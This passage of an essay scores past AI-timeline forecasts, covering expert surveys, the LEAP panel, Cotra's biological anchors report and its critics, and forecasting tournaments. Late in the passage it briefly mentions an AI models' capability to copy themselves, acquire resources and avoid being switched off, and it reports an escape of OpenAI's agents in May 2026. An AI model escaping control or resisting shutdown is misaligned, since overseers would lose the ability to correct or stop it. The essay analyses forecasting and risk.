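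This explanation makes Levermore's result somewhat less impressive, since a habit of saying "five to ten years" happened to produce accurate forecasts in 2016. It also suggests that researchers were slow to notice that progress had sped up, which is consistent with the HLMI dates.

Their largest miss was in mathematics. The 2016 respondents gave even odds that AI would prove theorems publishable in top journals by 2066. In the 2022 survey, the date had moved to 2037. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarises a fourth survey, from December 2024, as showing advanced AI to be "sooner than we thought". But Todd reports that the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a problem of that kind until about 2054. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes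 solution 21 months after that survey.

### A panel of 339 experts

Grace mostly hears from different people each time, and it can be hard to judge whether the milestones in her surveys have been reached. The Forecasting Research Institute designed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025, to avoid both problems. LEAP asks the same people new questions every month for three years and, wherever possible, asks for numerical forecasts that can be checked later. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a group of 339 experts, alongside 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

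Many of these experts would not count as AI researchers in Grace's survey. The group includes 76 computer scientists, 76 people who work in industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Some of the policy specialists come from institutes with roots in the AI risk community, such as GovAI. Profession seems to have made little difference to the experts' answers. In the first three rounds of questions, the institute compared every pair of professions on every relevant question and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons. That is about 8%, compared with the 5% or so expected by chance.

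Experts disagreed much more with the heads of AI companies. In January 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and that May he said that unemployment could reach 10–20% within five years. The median expert expected white-collar employment in the United States to keep growing, by 2% by 2030 rather than the 6.8% that past trends implied.

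Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts about AI progress. Their forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' 69% of the time. They predicted slower progress than the experts 26% of the time and faster progress 4% of the time. For instance, experts thought self-driving cars would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while superforecasters thought 8%.

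The institute had to correct one of its first headline results. It had reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. But the question had asked what share of the panel would, in December 2030, choose this scenario as the closest match to reality. An expert's answer to that question is not the probability they give the scenario, just as a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. Readers pointed this out, and in November 2025 the institute rewrote the claim as a prediction about the panel's votes.

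### The 2026 update and the results so far

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI directly. It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

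The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't moves the date of even odds to roughly 2057. This is later than the 2047 that Grace's respondents gave in 2023, even though HLMI includes physical work and LEAP's definition of AGI does not. The questions differ in other ways, so the comparison does not show that experts have become more sceptical. LEAP has repeated only one long-range question, about the size of AI's impact by 2040, and both experts and superforecasters raised their forecasts over nine months.

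People who work on existential risk now expect AGI much sooner than the surveyed AI researchers do. Before a summit on existential risk in February 2026, 59 attendees gave forecasts with a median of 2033. The two groups therefore disagree by well over a decade, and both have now given numerical forecasts.

The panel's short-range forecasts have mostly underestimated progress. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. GPT-5.2 solved only five of 15 problems, so luck could have played a part, but Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

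The results were similar for METR's measure of the longest software tasks that AI can finish with 80% reliability. Experts predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and superforecasters predicted 3.5. METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

The panel also underestimated progress in mathematics, though by less than Grace's respondents had. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which closed that September, the most optimistic quarter of experts gave at least a 50% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2030, while the most pessimistic quarter gave 10% or less. The median forecast for 2040 was 60%. OpenAI published its solution less than a year after the survey closed.

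Todd, who is on the panel, concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most, that experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. If he is right, knowing about AI helped more than general forecasting skill. But LEAP groups its experts by profession, so its published comparisons cannot show whether experts who worry about catastrophe forecast better than those who don't.

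The economic forecasts have a more mixed record. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%. But most also expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and they have been right.

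## The biological anchors report of 2020

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated when somebody would be able to afford to train a transformative AI, and arrived at a median of about 2050. Ajeya Cotra was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of work on AI risk. Survey respondents rarely explain the dates they give, but she explained hers in more than 200 pages. She wrote nearly every assumption down as a number, so later readers could check where she went wrong.

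Ajeya Cotra asked in what year an AI project could afford enough compute to train a single model whose copies would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. To answer this, she needed to know how much compute such a model would take with the algorithms of 2020, and when anyone could afford that much. She used existing trends as a starting point for the cost. To estimate the amount of compute, she used the human brain, the only working example of general intelligence she had, to make six rough estimates, or anchors.

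### Six guesses at the cost of a mind

Cotra put the brain's speed at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, ten times Moravec's figure. She assumed that an AI designed with the methods of 2020 would be less efficient and would need about 10¹⁶. A neural network of the usual type running at that speed would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The compute needed to train it would be

$$C = F \times H \times D$$

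where F is the number of operations the model performs for each second of experience, D is the number of examples it learns from, and H is the length of an example in seconds. Cotra called H the effective horizon length. It is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word finds out at once, while one that is learning to run a company might have to wait for months.

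H was her biggest source of uncertainty, so she used three ranges: from one second to 17 minutes, from 17 minutes to 12 days, and from 12 days to 32 years. The middle of the medium range, on a logarithmic scale, is about nine hours, or 32,000 seconds. Her median for that range corresponds to about 10¹⁴ examples:

$$10^{16} \times 32{,}000 \times 10^{14} \approx 3\times10^{34}$$

This is about a hundred billion times the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

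The other three anchors are stranger. For the genome anchor, Cotra kept the long horizon but cut the number of parameters to 7.5 × 10⁸, the number of bytes in the human genome. Yudkowsky had also used this figure in an argument in 2008. For the lifetime anchor, she multiplied the brain's speed by 32 years and got 10²⁴ operations, only about three times GPT-3's total. She then raised this a thousandfold, partly because neural networks need far more data than children do. She estimated that GPT-3 had already been trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text. For the evolution anchor, she added up the activity of every nervous system since the first animals with neurons, assuming that the average one was about as powerful as that of a nematode, a tiny worm.

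Finally, Cotra lowered the probability that very little computation would be enough. She reasoned that if 10²⁴ operations were enough, some rich company would probably have trained a transformative AI already.

| Anchor | Median compute (FLOP) | Weight | Better algorithms halve it every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 3 years |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 years |
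| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2 years |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years |
| More than any of these | – | 10% | – |

The medium-horizon anchor has 35% of the weight on each side of it, so it largely determines the median.

### From a cost to a date

Cotra expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion. After that, she had spending double about every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. She expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years. A training run becomes affordable in the first year t when

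$$S(t)\,p(t) \ge R(t)$$

where S is the budget, p is the number of operations a dollar buys, and R is the number of operations required, which falls as algorithms improve.

By Cotra's figures, a dollar would buy about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations in 2025, so $1 billion would buy 4 × 10²⁶. The medium-horizon anchor requires about 75 million times as many. At their initial rates, the three trends together would shrink that gap by a factor of 2^(1/2 + 1/2.5 + 1/2), or about 2.6, every year and close it in about 19 years, by 2044. Cotra's dates were later because she assumed that each trend would slow as it approached a limit.

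The full model gave transformative AI an 8% chance of becoming affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, according to Epoch AI's summary. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

Cotra revised her forecast in August 2022, before ChatGPT came out. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. She had lowered her bar for what counted as transformative, come to think that training on short horizons might be enough, and seen AI improve surprisingly fast. According to Scott Alexander, in remarks collected on the wiki page *Ajeya Cotra*, a new model by her colleague Tom Davidson also helped to persuade her.

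Davidson's main addition was to let AI speed up AI research before it could do everything a person can. His summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), uses effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. He guessed that an AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as one able to do a fifth of them, weighted by economic value. The model's median time to cross that gap is three years, according to the abstract published by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Crossing it in three years requires effective compute to grow about 22-fold a year, far faster than Cotra's trends.

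### The parameter that was wrong

In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's data on what had happened since 2020. *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (Alexander, 2026) used the comparison to explain why Cotra's date now looks too late. Davidson had accounted for AI speeding up AI research, but this moved the median only from 2053 to 2043. AI had also barely begun to speed up research since 2020, so something else must have been wrong.

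The forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close. Cotra and Davidson ignored the increasing length of training runs, but their largest error was underestimating algorithmic progress. They expected better algorithms to make each unit of compute about 1.3 times as useful every year, but the actual figure was about 3. Effective compute therefore grew about 10.7-fold a year, rather than the 3.6-fold they had expected.

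Errors in a growth rate compound. If effective compute has to grow by twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the distance from GPT-3 to the medium-horizon anchor, and grows by a constant factor g each year, the number of years is

$$T = \frac{12}{\log_{10} g}$$

The forecast of 3.6-fold annual growth in effective compute implies that compute alone would grow about 2.8-fold a year (3.6 divided by 1.3). Compute actually grew 3.6-fold a year, matching the forecast for effective compute only by coincidence.

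| Assumption | Compute growth | Algorithmic gain | Combined | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 21.6 |
| Correct only compute | 3.6 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 17.9 |
| Correct only algorithms | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8.3 | 13.0 |
| Correct both | 3.6 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 11.7 |

Correcting algorithmic progress alone removes nearly nine of the ten years' difference.

Cotra had warned that she had done "very little research" on this input. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who measured how much compute it took to match the 2012 image network. By 2019 it took 44 times less, a halving about every 16 months. She assumed that compute requirements for transformative AI would halve more slowly, every two to three and a half years, because researchers have no benchmark for it that they can aim at directly, as they do for sorting photographs.

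Her caution caused only part of the error. If she had used Hernandez and Brown's rate unchanged, algorithms would have improved about 1.7-fold a year and the twelve orders of magnitude would have taken 18 years, still five years too many. The rest of the error came from the measurement itself. As Alexander explains, later research found that algorithmic progress is much slower on easy tasks than on hard ones, and matching a 2012 network had become an easy task.

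When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, it gave a date of about 2030. Alexander presents this as the result of faster growth, but Crox had also lowered the amount of compute AGI would need, reasoning that existing AI could already do a small share of AI research. The 2030 date therefore also depends on a correction that nobody can test yet. The example with constant growth gives an earlier date than Cotra's report did. Growth of 3.6-fold from 2020 would have covered the distance by the early 2040s, but she reached the 2050s, partly because she expected growth to slow after 2025.

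The choice of anchor matters more than Alexander suggests. He also argues that the high and low anchors cancel out and that the differences between them are small compared with twelve orders of magnitude. They do cancel out, but the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors are seven orders of magnitude apart, which is nearly 13 years at 3.6-fold annual growth, more than the whole error from algorithms. Several researchers had told Cotra that most training compute might go into learning to predict what comes next, which would favour the short horizon. That view has held up well, since today's agents can work for hours at a time and much of their training still consists of predicting the next word. Growth of 10.7-fold a year from GPT-3 in 2020 would reach the short-horizon anchor in about seven years.

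### What the critics got right

Yudkowsky attacked the report in December 2021. He argued that brains and computers use operations so differently that counting the brain's operations gives no useful estimate of what an AI needs. He also expected someone to discover a new approach to AI that would make the calculation irrelevant. According to Alexander's paraphrase in *Bio Anchors*, he grudgingly placed the computation needed to train an AI somewhere between the amount used by evolution and the amount used in a human childhood, and thought new methods would move it towards the childhood end.

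No such new approach has appeared. The leading models of 2026 are still large neural networks whose abilities grow with compute, as Cotra assumed. But Yudkowsky also argued more simply that if deep learning was going to take until 2050, people looking for something better would probably find it first, so either way AI would arrive sooner than Cotra thought. Alexander considers this argument basically correct, although the success of deep learning, rather than a replacement for it, shortened timelines.

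A reply to Alexander on LessWrong argued that Yudkowsky had won more clearly. It counted the shift since 2024 to models that reason at length as the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind, and noted that GPT-5 probably used no more than about ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. One commenter objected that the new method had brought perhaps two years of progress almost for free, but that reasoning for longer soon costs more than hiring a person. This is a good point, and long reasoning is better described as an extension of deep learning than as a new approach. But it did weaken the link between training compute and ability on which Cotra's method depends.

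The same reply objected to averaging the anchors at all. Rough estimates are often surprisingly accurate because their errors partly cancel. With five inputs, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the result is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. But this works only if every input is connected to the answer, and nematodes have no obvious connection to the computation needed to train an AI. The reply argued that if a method can produce the evolution anchor, readers should also distrust the anchors that look sensible.

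This is a fair criticism of the method, but the nematodes had little effect on the median and mattered more to the late dates. Cotra put equal weight on either side of the medium-horizon anchor, so she could have dropped the extremes and got almost the same median. She gave a combined 20% to the evolution anchor and the possibility that even evolution's total computation would not be enough. That is most of the reason the model gave a 22% chance that nobody could afford transformative AI this century.

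The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist thought the report mostly restated an assumption that computers would keep getting cheaper. If they do so for long enough, even replaying evolution becomes affordable. This criticism was wrong about the years that now matter most. In Cotra's model, cheaper hardware provides less than a third of the initial growth after 2025, and most of the rest comes from spending and algorithms. Hardware becomes more important only later, as spending approaches its limit. But Nostalgebraist also identified the report's largest error, remarking in passing that Cotra had based her forecast of algorithmic progress on one paper about image classifiers and wondering how far anyone should trust it.

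Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made the criticism that has held up best. In 2022 he argued that algorithms were improving faster than Cotra assumed, and his own version of her model, made with two more years of data, gave a median of 2036. His more original point was that she had been too confident, because she had entered the rates of algorithmic progress and falling prices as single numbers although she was unsure of both. In the example with constant growth, someone who gave a 30% chance to threefold algorithmic progress would have given at least a 30% chance to crossing the twelve orders of magnitude by 2033. Cotra's spreadsheet let readers try other values, but her published probabilities did not include that uncertainty.

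David Schneider-Joseph raised a different problem after reading Alexander's review. Cotra had judged how far AI lagged behind the brain partly by comparing other machines with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that these comparisons have little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have produced much the same estimate twenty years earlier or later. In *Open Thread 422* (2026), Alexander said he had not heard this objection before and asked whether everyone had missed it.

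The objection is serious because it concerns how much compute a transformative AI needs, the half of the model that no one can check until such an AI exists. Cotra's estimates did reflect the algorithms of 2020 in another way, since she used measurements of how much data neural networks need as they grow. But a defender of her approach conceded in 2025 that the written support for comparing machines with nature was small and fragile. He suggested repeating the comparison with machines from 1950 or 2000 to see whether the gap between human and natural designs stays about the same.

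### Better premises than date

The report contains some impressive foresight. In July 2020 Cotra described how a company might automate customer service by training a language model on internet text, adjusting it using transcripts of real calls, and then improving it by reinforcement learning from people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI made ChatGPT in a broadly similar way more than two years later. She also suggested training models to program by rewarding code that ran without errors and passed tests, which is now standard. These methods were already in the research literature, and GPT-3 had just appeared, so she was taking less of a risk than Legg had in 2009. But most mainstream experts had the same information and, to judge by the surveys, did not change their minds.

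She also did much better on spending than superforecasters, who answered several questions close to her inputs in a 2022 tournament. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, compares the two:

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million by the end of 2024 |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
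| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Better algorithms halve the requirement every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The superforecasters made their forecast two years after Cotra made hers, but by 2023 companies had already spent more than the superforecasters' figure for 2024. Putting all their answers into her model moves its median to about 2090. They themselves expected transformative AI even later, giving it only a 3.75% chance by 2070, under a definition based on very rapid economic growth. They came closer than Cotra on algorithms, but they were asked about image classification, so this may be partly luck.

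Cotra's reasoning was more distinctive than her date. She understood the role of compute much better than the typical surveyed AI researcher, but comparing their medians would not reveal this. Her median was 2050, only about ten years earlier than the 2060 that researchers gave around the same time, and the definitions differ enough to make even that gap uncertain. Her 8% probability for the years before 2030 was also close to the 10% that researchers gave in the 2022 survey.

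Alexander says that Cotra's original median "no longer seems plausible". Many people who work on AI risk would agree, and they now typically forecast transformative AI in the early 2030s. But it doesn't exist yet, and the median expert on the LEAP panel still chose 2050 in the spring of 2026. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, Cotra will have given that outcome less than one chance in ten. Her original forecast will look fairly accurate if it arrives in 2045, and many of the people who now dismiss her forecast will have predicted too early a date.

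The same uncertainty affects Yudkowsky's side. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, summarised his old reply to Cotra as saying that neither of them knew the date, but that if she insisted on a direction, hers was too late. A commenter answered that he had implied dates of his own. In 2017 he bet the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds that AI would kill everyone by January 2030, and soon after ChatGPT's release he suggested that children conceived then might not live to see kindergarten. Both were partly jokes, but the commenter treated them as forecasts and calculated that Yudkowsky would beat Cotra only if an AI capable of replacing humanity arrived before about 2037.

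Holden Karnofsky, who helped to lead Open Philanthropy, offered another defence in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He argued that the method is best at setting limits on when transformative AI will arrive. Training one enormous model with the algorithms of 2020 is a crude way to get it, so if that becomes affordable by some year, a cleverer method may well arrive sooner. On this reading, the report has aged well, because 2050 was a date by which transformative AI would probably have arrived. But Cotra also gave 2050 as her median, not just as an outer limit.

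Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the scenario forecast *AI 2027*, used the same framework to reach a much earlier date. Commenting on the announcement of Cotra's report, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), he called it the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines and compared it with a climate model. But he thought she had overestimated how much compute an AI would need. He recalls that when he adjusted her spreadsheet to match his views, the median was about 2030.

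Yudkowsky took this as proof that the framework was uninformative. He argued that if it could give either 2030 or 2050, people must be choosing inputs to match an intuition they already had. Kokotajlo answered that trying the model had changed his intuitions. That is good evidence that the framework was useful to him, but Yudkowsky's complaint still applies to anyone who cites it as independent support for a date. The difference between 2030 and 2050 came from a guess about how much compute a mind requires, which neither Kokotajlo nor Cotra had a way to measure.

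### Whose forecast was it?

Cotra wrote on the first page that the report did not represent Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". The report grew out of discussions with two of the foundation's technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, but she said her conclusions were her own. When she shared the draft in September 2020, she warned that the numbers were still changing and asked people not to circulate it widely.

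Yudkowsky does not think this disclaimer settles much. He says Open Philanthropy based its funding on the beliefs that AGI was about thirty years away and that the chance of AI ruining everything was below 10%. He remembers its staff telling him in person that Cotra's report was representative, as was one by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe from AI at about 5%. He invited anyone with inside knowledge to prove him wrong with evidence that people with shorter timelines had been able to direct substantial funding before ChatGPT. He said it would not be enough to show that staff had been free to disagree.

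The replies partly confirmed his description. One researcher who had seen some of the foundation's thinking agreed that its views in 2020 included a median timeline of roughly thirty years and a 10% chance of ruin. Karnofsky had written in 2021 that Cotra's method was the biggest influence on his own timelines, apart from his trust in other people's judgement. The disclaimer was accurate because the foundation had no official date, but Cotra's forecast was close to what its leaders thought.

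Yudkowsky's claim about funding fared worse. Several people replied that the foundation had put most of its AI safety money into work that would matter if AI came early or proved especially dangerous, because money could make the most difference in those cases. Karnofsky had said in 2016 that he saw at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, and that he would otherwise have given the subject a lower priority. One former grantee remembered asking a staff member for an opinion and getting no answer, because the foundation did not want its grantees to adopt its beliefs.

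These are mostly recollections, years later, by people who worked with the foundation or took its money, so they are not neutral. One reply supports Yudkowsky's suspicion that outsiders heard a more cautious view than insiders held. Its writer recalls a private talk in 2018 at which people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy because they feared drawing others into building AI.

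Yudkowsky was unmoved by the 10%. He compared Open Philanthropy to a man in an expensive suit who tells passengers on a sinking ship, just as they start looking for the lifeboats, that it has a 10% chance of going down within the week. The comparison assumes that Open Philanthropy was slowing down people who would otherwise have acted, but in 2016 hardly anyone else was offering money to prepare for AI. The dispute over grants doesn't change the forecast, though. A funder can sensibly prepare for something it considers unlikely, and if it happens, the funder deserves credit for preparing but not for predicting it.

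## Forecasts scored side by side in 2022

The superforecasters who expected training runs to stay cheap took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters about threats to humanity and the technologies behind them. Both groups gave probabilities for the same questions at the same time. Almost nobody had arranged such a comparison before. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

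Participants first made forecasts alone, then in teams drawn from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing what other teams had said. The organisers offered bonuses for accurate short-range forecasts and asked everyone to explain their reasoning. The explanations totalled more than five million words.

### Who the experts were

The 80 experts included 32 AI specialists, 15 people who studied long-run risks in general, 12 specialists each in biological and nuclear risk, and 9 in climate. On questions about AI, the institute's "domain experts" are the AI specialists. Its comparison of domain experts with superforecasters on these questions therefore rests on at most 32 experts, and probably fewer on any one question, because the organisers assigned each participant only some of the short-range questions.

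Many of the experts had ties to the AI risk community. The organisers wrote to groups working on existential risk as well as to university departments and company laboratories, and posted a call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, on effective altruism's main online forum. About 500 people applied. In Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director calls the resulting group "a convenience sample" and warns against treating it as representative. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 44% had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

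Those percentages cover all 80 experts. If the AI specialists were typical, about 13 of the 32 had been to a meetup. The true number may be lower, because the 15 experts who study long-run risks for a living were probably the most likely to have gone. If all 15 had, the rate among the other experts would be 29%, which would mean about nine of the AI specialists. Going to a meetup is also a weak sign of belonging to a movement. The AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, below the 5% that ordinary AI researchers gave Grace for an extremely bad outcome.

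The AI specialists were a mix of mainstream experts and members of the AI risk community. Comparing them with superforecasters tests whether knowing about AI helps more than general forecasting skill. It can't show whether the AI risk community forecast better than mainstream experts, because both were in the specialist group.

### Four surprises about AI

The AI specialists did better than the superforecasters on four prominent questions about AI. Three concerned benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from high school to professional level; and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages. The fourth asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the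 probability each group had given to what happened:

| Question | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The first three rows presumably give the chance of a benchmark score at least as high as the actual one, since the chance of any exact score would be tiny.

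The ratios measure how strongly each result favours the specialists. If the four questions were independent, the ratios would multiply:

$$2.3 \times 3.5 \times 2.2 \times 3.7 \approx 65$$

Someone who began with no idea which group understood AI better would then be about 98% sure that it was the specialists.

But the questions were far from independent. The same general improvement in language models raised the scores on all three benchmarks and led to the Olympiad result, so whether forecasters expected that improvement would have determined how well they did on all four questions. In the extreme case, where one underlying trend decided all four results, together they would provide about as much evidence as one of them. The typical ratio for a single question is 2.8, which would move a neutral observer from 50% to only 74%. The combined ratio is somewhere between 2.8 and 65, and probably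 much nearer 2.8.

The specialists forecast better than the superforecasters, but both groups were mostly wrong. The specialists gave each of the four outcomes less than even odds, with an average of 25%. The superforecasters averaged 10%. Later expert panels have shown the same order.

### Equal accuracy overall

Across all 38 questions, the specialists' advantage disappeared. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Members of the public who answered similar questions scored about as well as a tournament participant at the 3rd percentile.

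The specialists' forecasts about climate technology were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Specialists expected a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists also expected machines to remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 320,000 tonnes, but the actual figure was 10,000.

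Specialists in AI and climate technology both expected faster progress in their fields than the superforecasters did. This made the AI specialists more accurate and the climate specialists less accurate. That weakens the case for crediting the AI specialists with special insight, because people may tend to be optimistic about the field they choose. The AI specialists may still have had good reasons for their forecasts, but someone optimistic about hydrogen would have sounded much the same in 2022. The tournament had only nine climate specialists, so the contrast between the fields is at most weak evidence.

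In both groups, the typical participant failed to outperform two very simple methods, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change method, but they still didn't beat trend extrapolation.

The simple methods had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The results also cover all 38 questions together, so they don't show that extending a trendline would have predicted the AI benchmarks. Still, trusting trendlines is a good habit, but a formula that did only that was at least as accurate as the typical expert, which makes Aschenbrenner's boast about people who "trusted the trendlines" less impressive.

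### Accuracy and worry

Superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and AI specialists put it about eight times as high. The specialists also did better on the AI questions, but that doesn't necessarily make their higher estimate more trustworthy.

The nuclear specialists' estimates weaken this argument. They rated extinction from nuclear war about seven times as likely as superforecasters did, and better forecasts of AI benchmarks would not explain that gap. Specialists apparently tend to worry more about the danger they study. But experts and superforecasters gave almost identical estimates, about 0.004%, for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, where both groups could start from a historical record.

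The institute also checked whether the more accurate individuals were more worried. It divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This result counts against Matthews's inference that good forecasts make warnings trustworthy, and equally against Garfinkel's that bad forecasts make them untrustworthy. But the overall scores could hide a link between forecasting AI well and worrying about it, because someone who foresaw the MATH result and badly misjudged hydrogen would look average. Skilled forecasters also don't all agree about the danger. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI this century at 25%,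 barring an earlier catastrophe.

The organisers hoped months of argument would bring the two sides together. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side moved the other much. Tired or careless participants may have been part of the reason. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and one participant recalled somebody estimating that fewer than 100 more people would ever live. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took AI seriously, found that many of the others suspected recent progress was the same hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

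Carelessness doesn't explain much of the disagreement, however. In a follow-up project, the institute brought together 22 people chosen for their opposing views. The worried side put the risk of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptical side put it at 0.1%. The participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject, and Karger thinks they came to understand one another's arguments well. They then looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and ought to change somebody's mind. The answer to the best question they found was expected to narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point.

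The two sides hardly disagreed about what AI would eventually be able to do. Sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically important mental work, and the worried side gave 88%. They also gave similar odds of an AI-caused disaster over the next thousand years, 30% from the sceptics and 40% from the worried side, under a broader definition that included the death of half of humanity. They disagreed mostly about how soon such a disaster would happen, and better forecasts of benchmark scores would do little to settle that.

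Both sides expected to change their views if an independent body such as METR concluded that the best AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance by 2030, and said it would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 1%. That would still be far below the worried side's initial estimate. The escape of OpenAI's agents in May 2026 resembles part of that description, though the question depended on an evaluator's verdict about what models can do, not on a single incident.

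### Steinhardt's benchmarks

The tournament's participants could have learned from an earlier failure. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of four AI benchmarks through the forecasting company Hypermind, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. Steinhardt had coauthored *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Amodei, and Open Philanthropy funded the forecasts, so the AI risk community was partly checking its own expectations.

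At the time, the best model solved 6.9% of the MATH problems. The forecasters expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt had expected much slower progress. He called the forecasts a big update for him and wrote that the pace they implied "still just seems wild to me".

The forecasters were far too cautious. By the end of June 2022, the best score was 50.3%, nearly what they had expected for 2025. In his talk *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022), Steinhardt said progress had been much faster than predicted. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he recalled that the first year's results had fallen at the far upper end of what forecasters thought possible, and that he and the experts he had talked to had also underestimated progress.

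One forecaster pointed out that Hypermind's website limited how wide a range a person could enter, but he thought the MATH result would very probably have exceeded his 95th percentile even without that limit. Steinhardt wondered whether Hypermind's forecasters were weak on AI or hadn't tried hard enough, but the results also surprised some very good forecasters he had consulted who specialised in AI.

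Progress was slow on another benchmark, which measured whether image classifiers could resist tiny changes designed to fool them. Steinhardt found the combined results worrying because they suggested that AI's abilities were improving quickly while its safety properties were not. A forecaster who simply expected everything in AI to go faster would have missed this difference.

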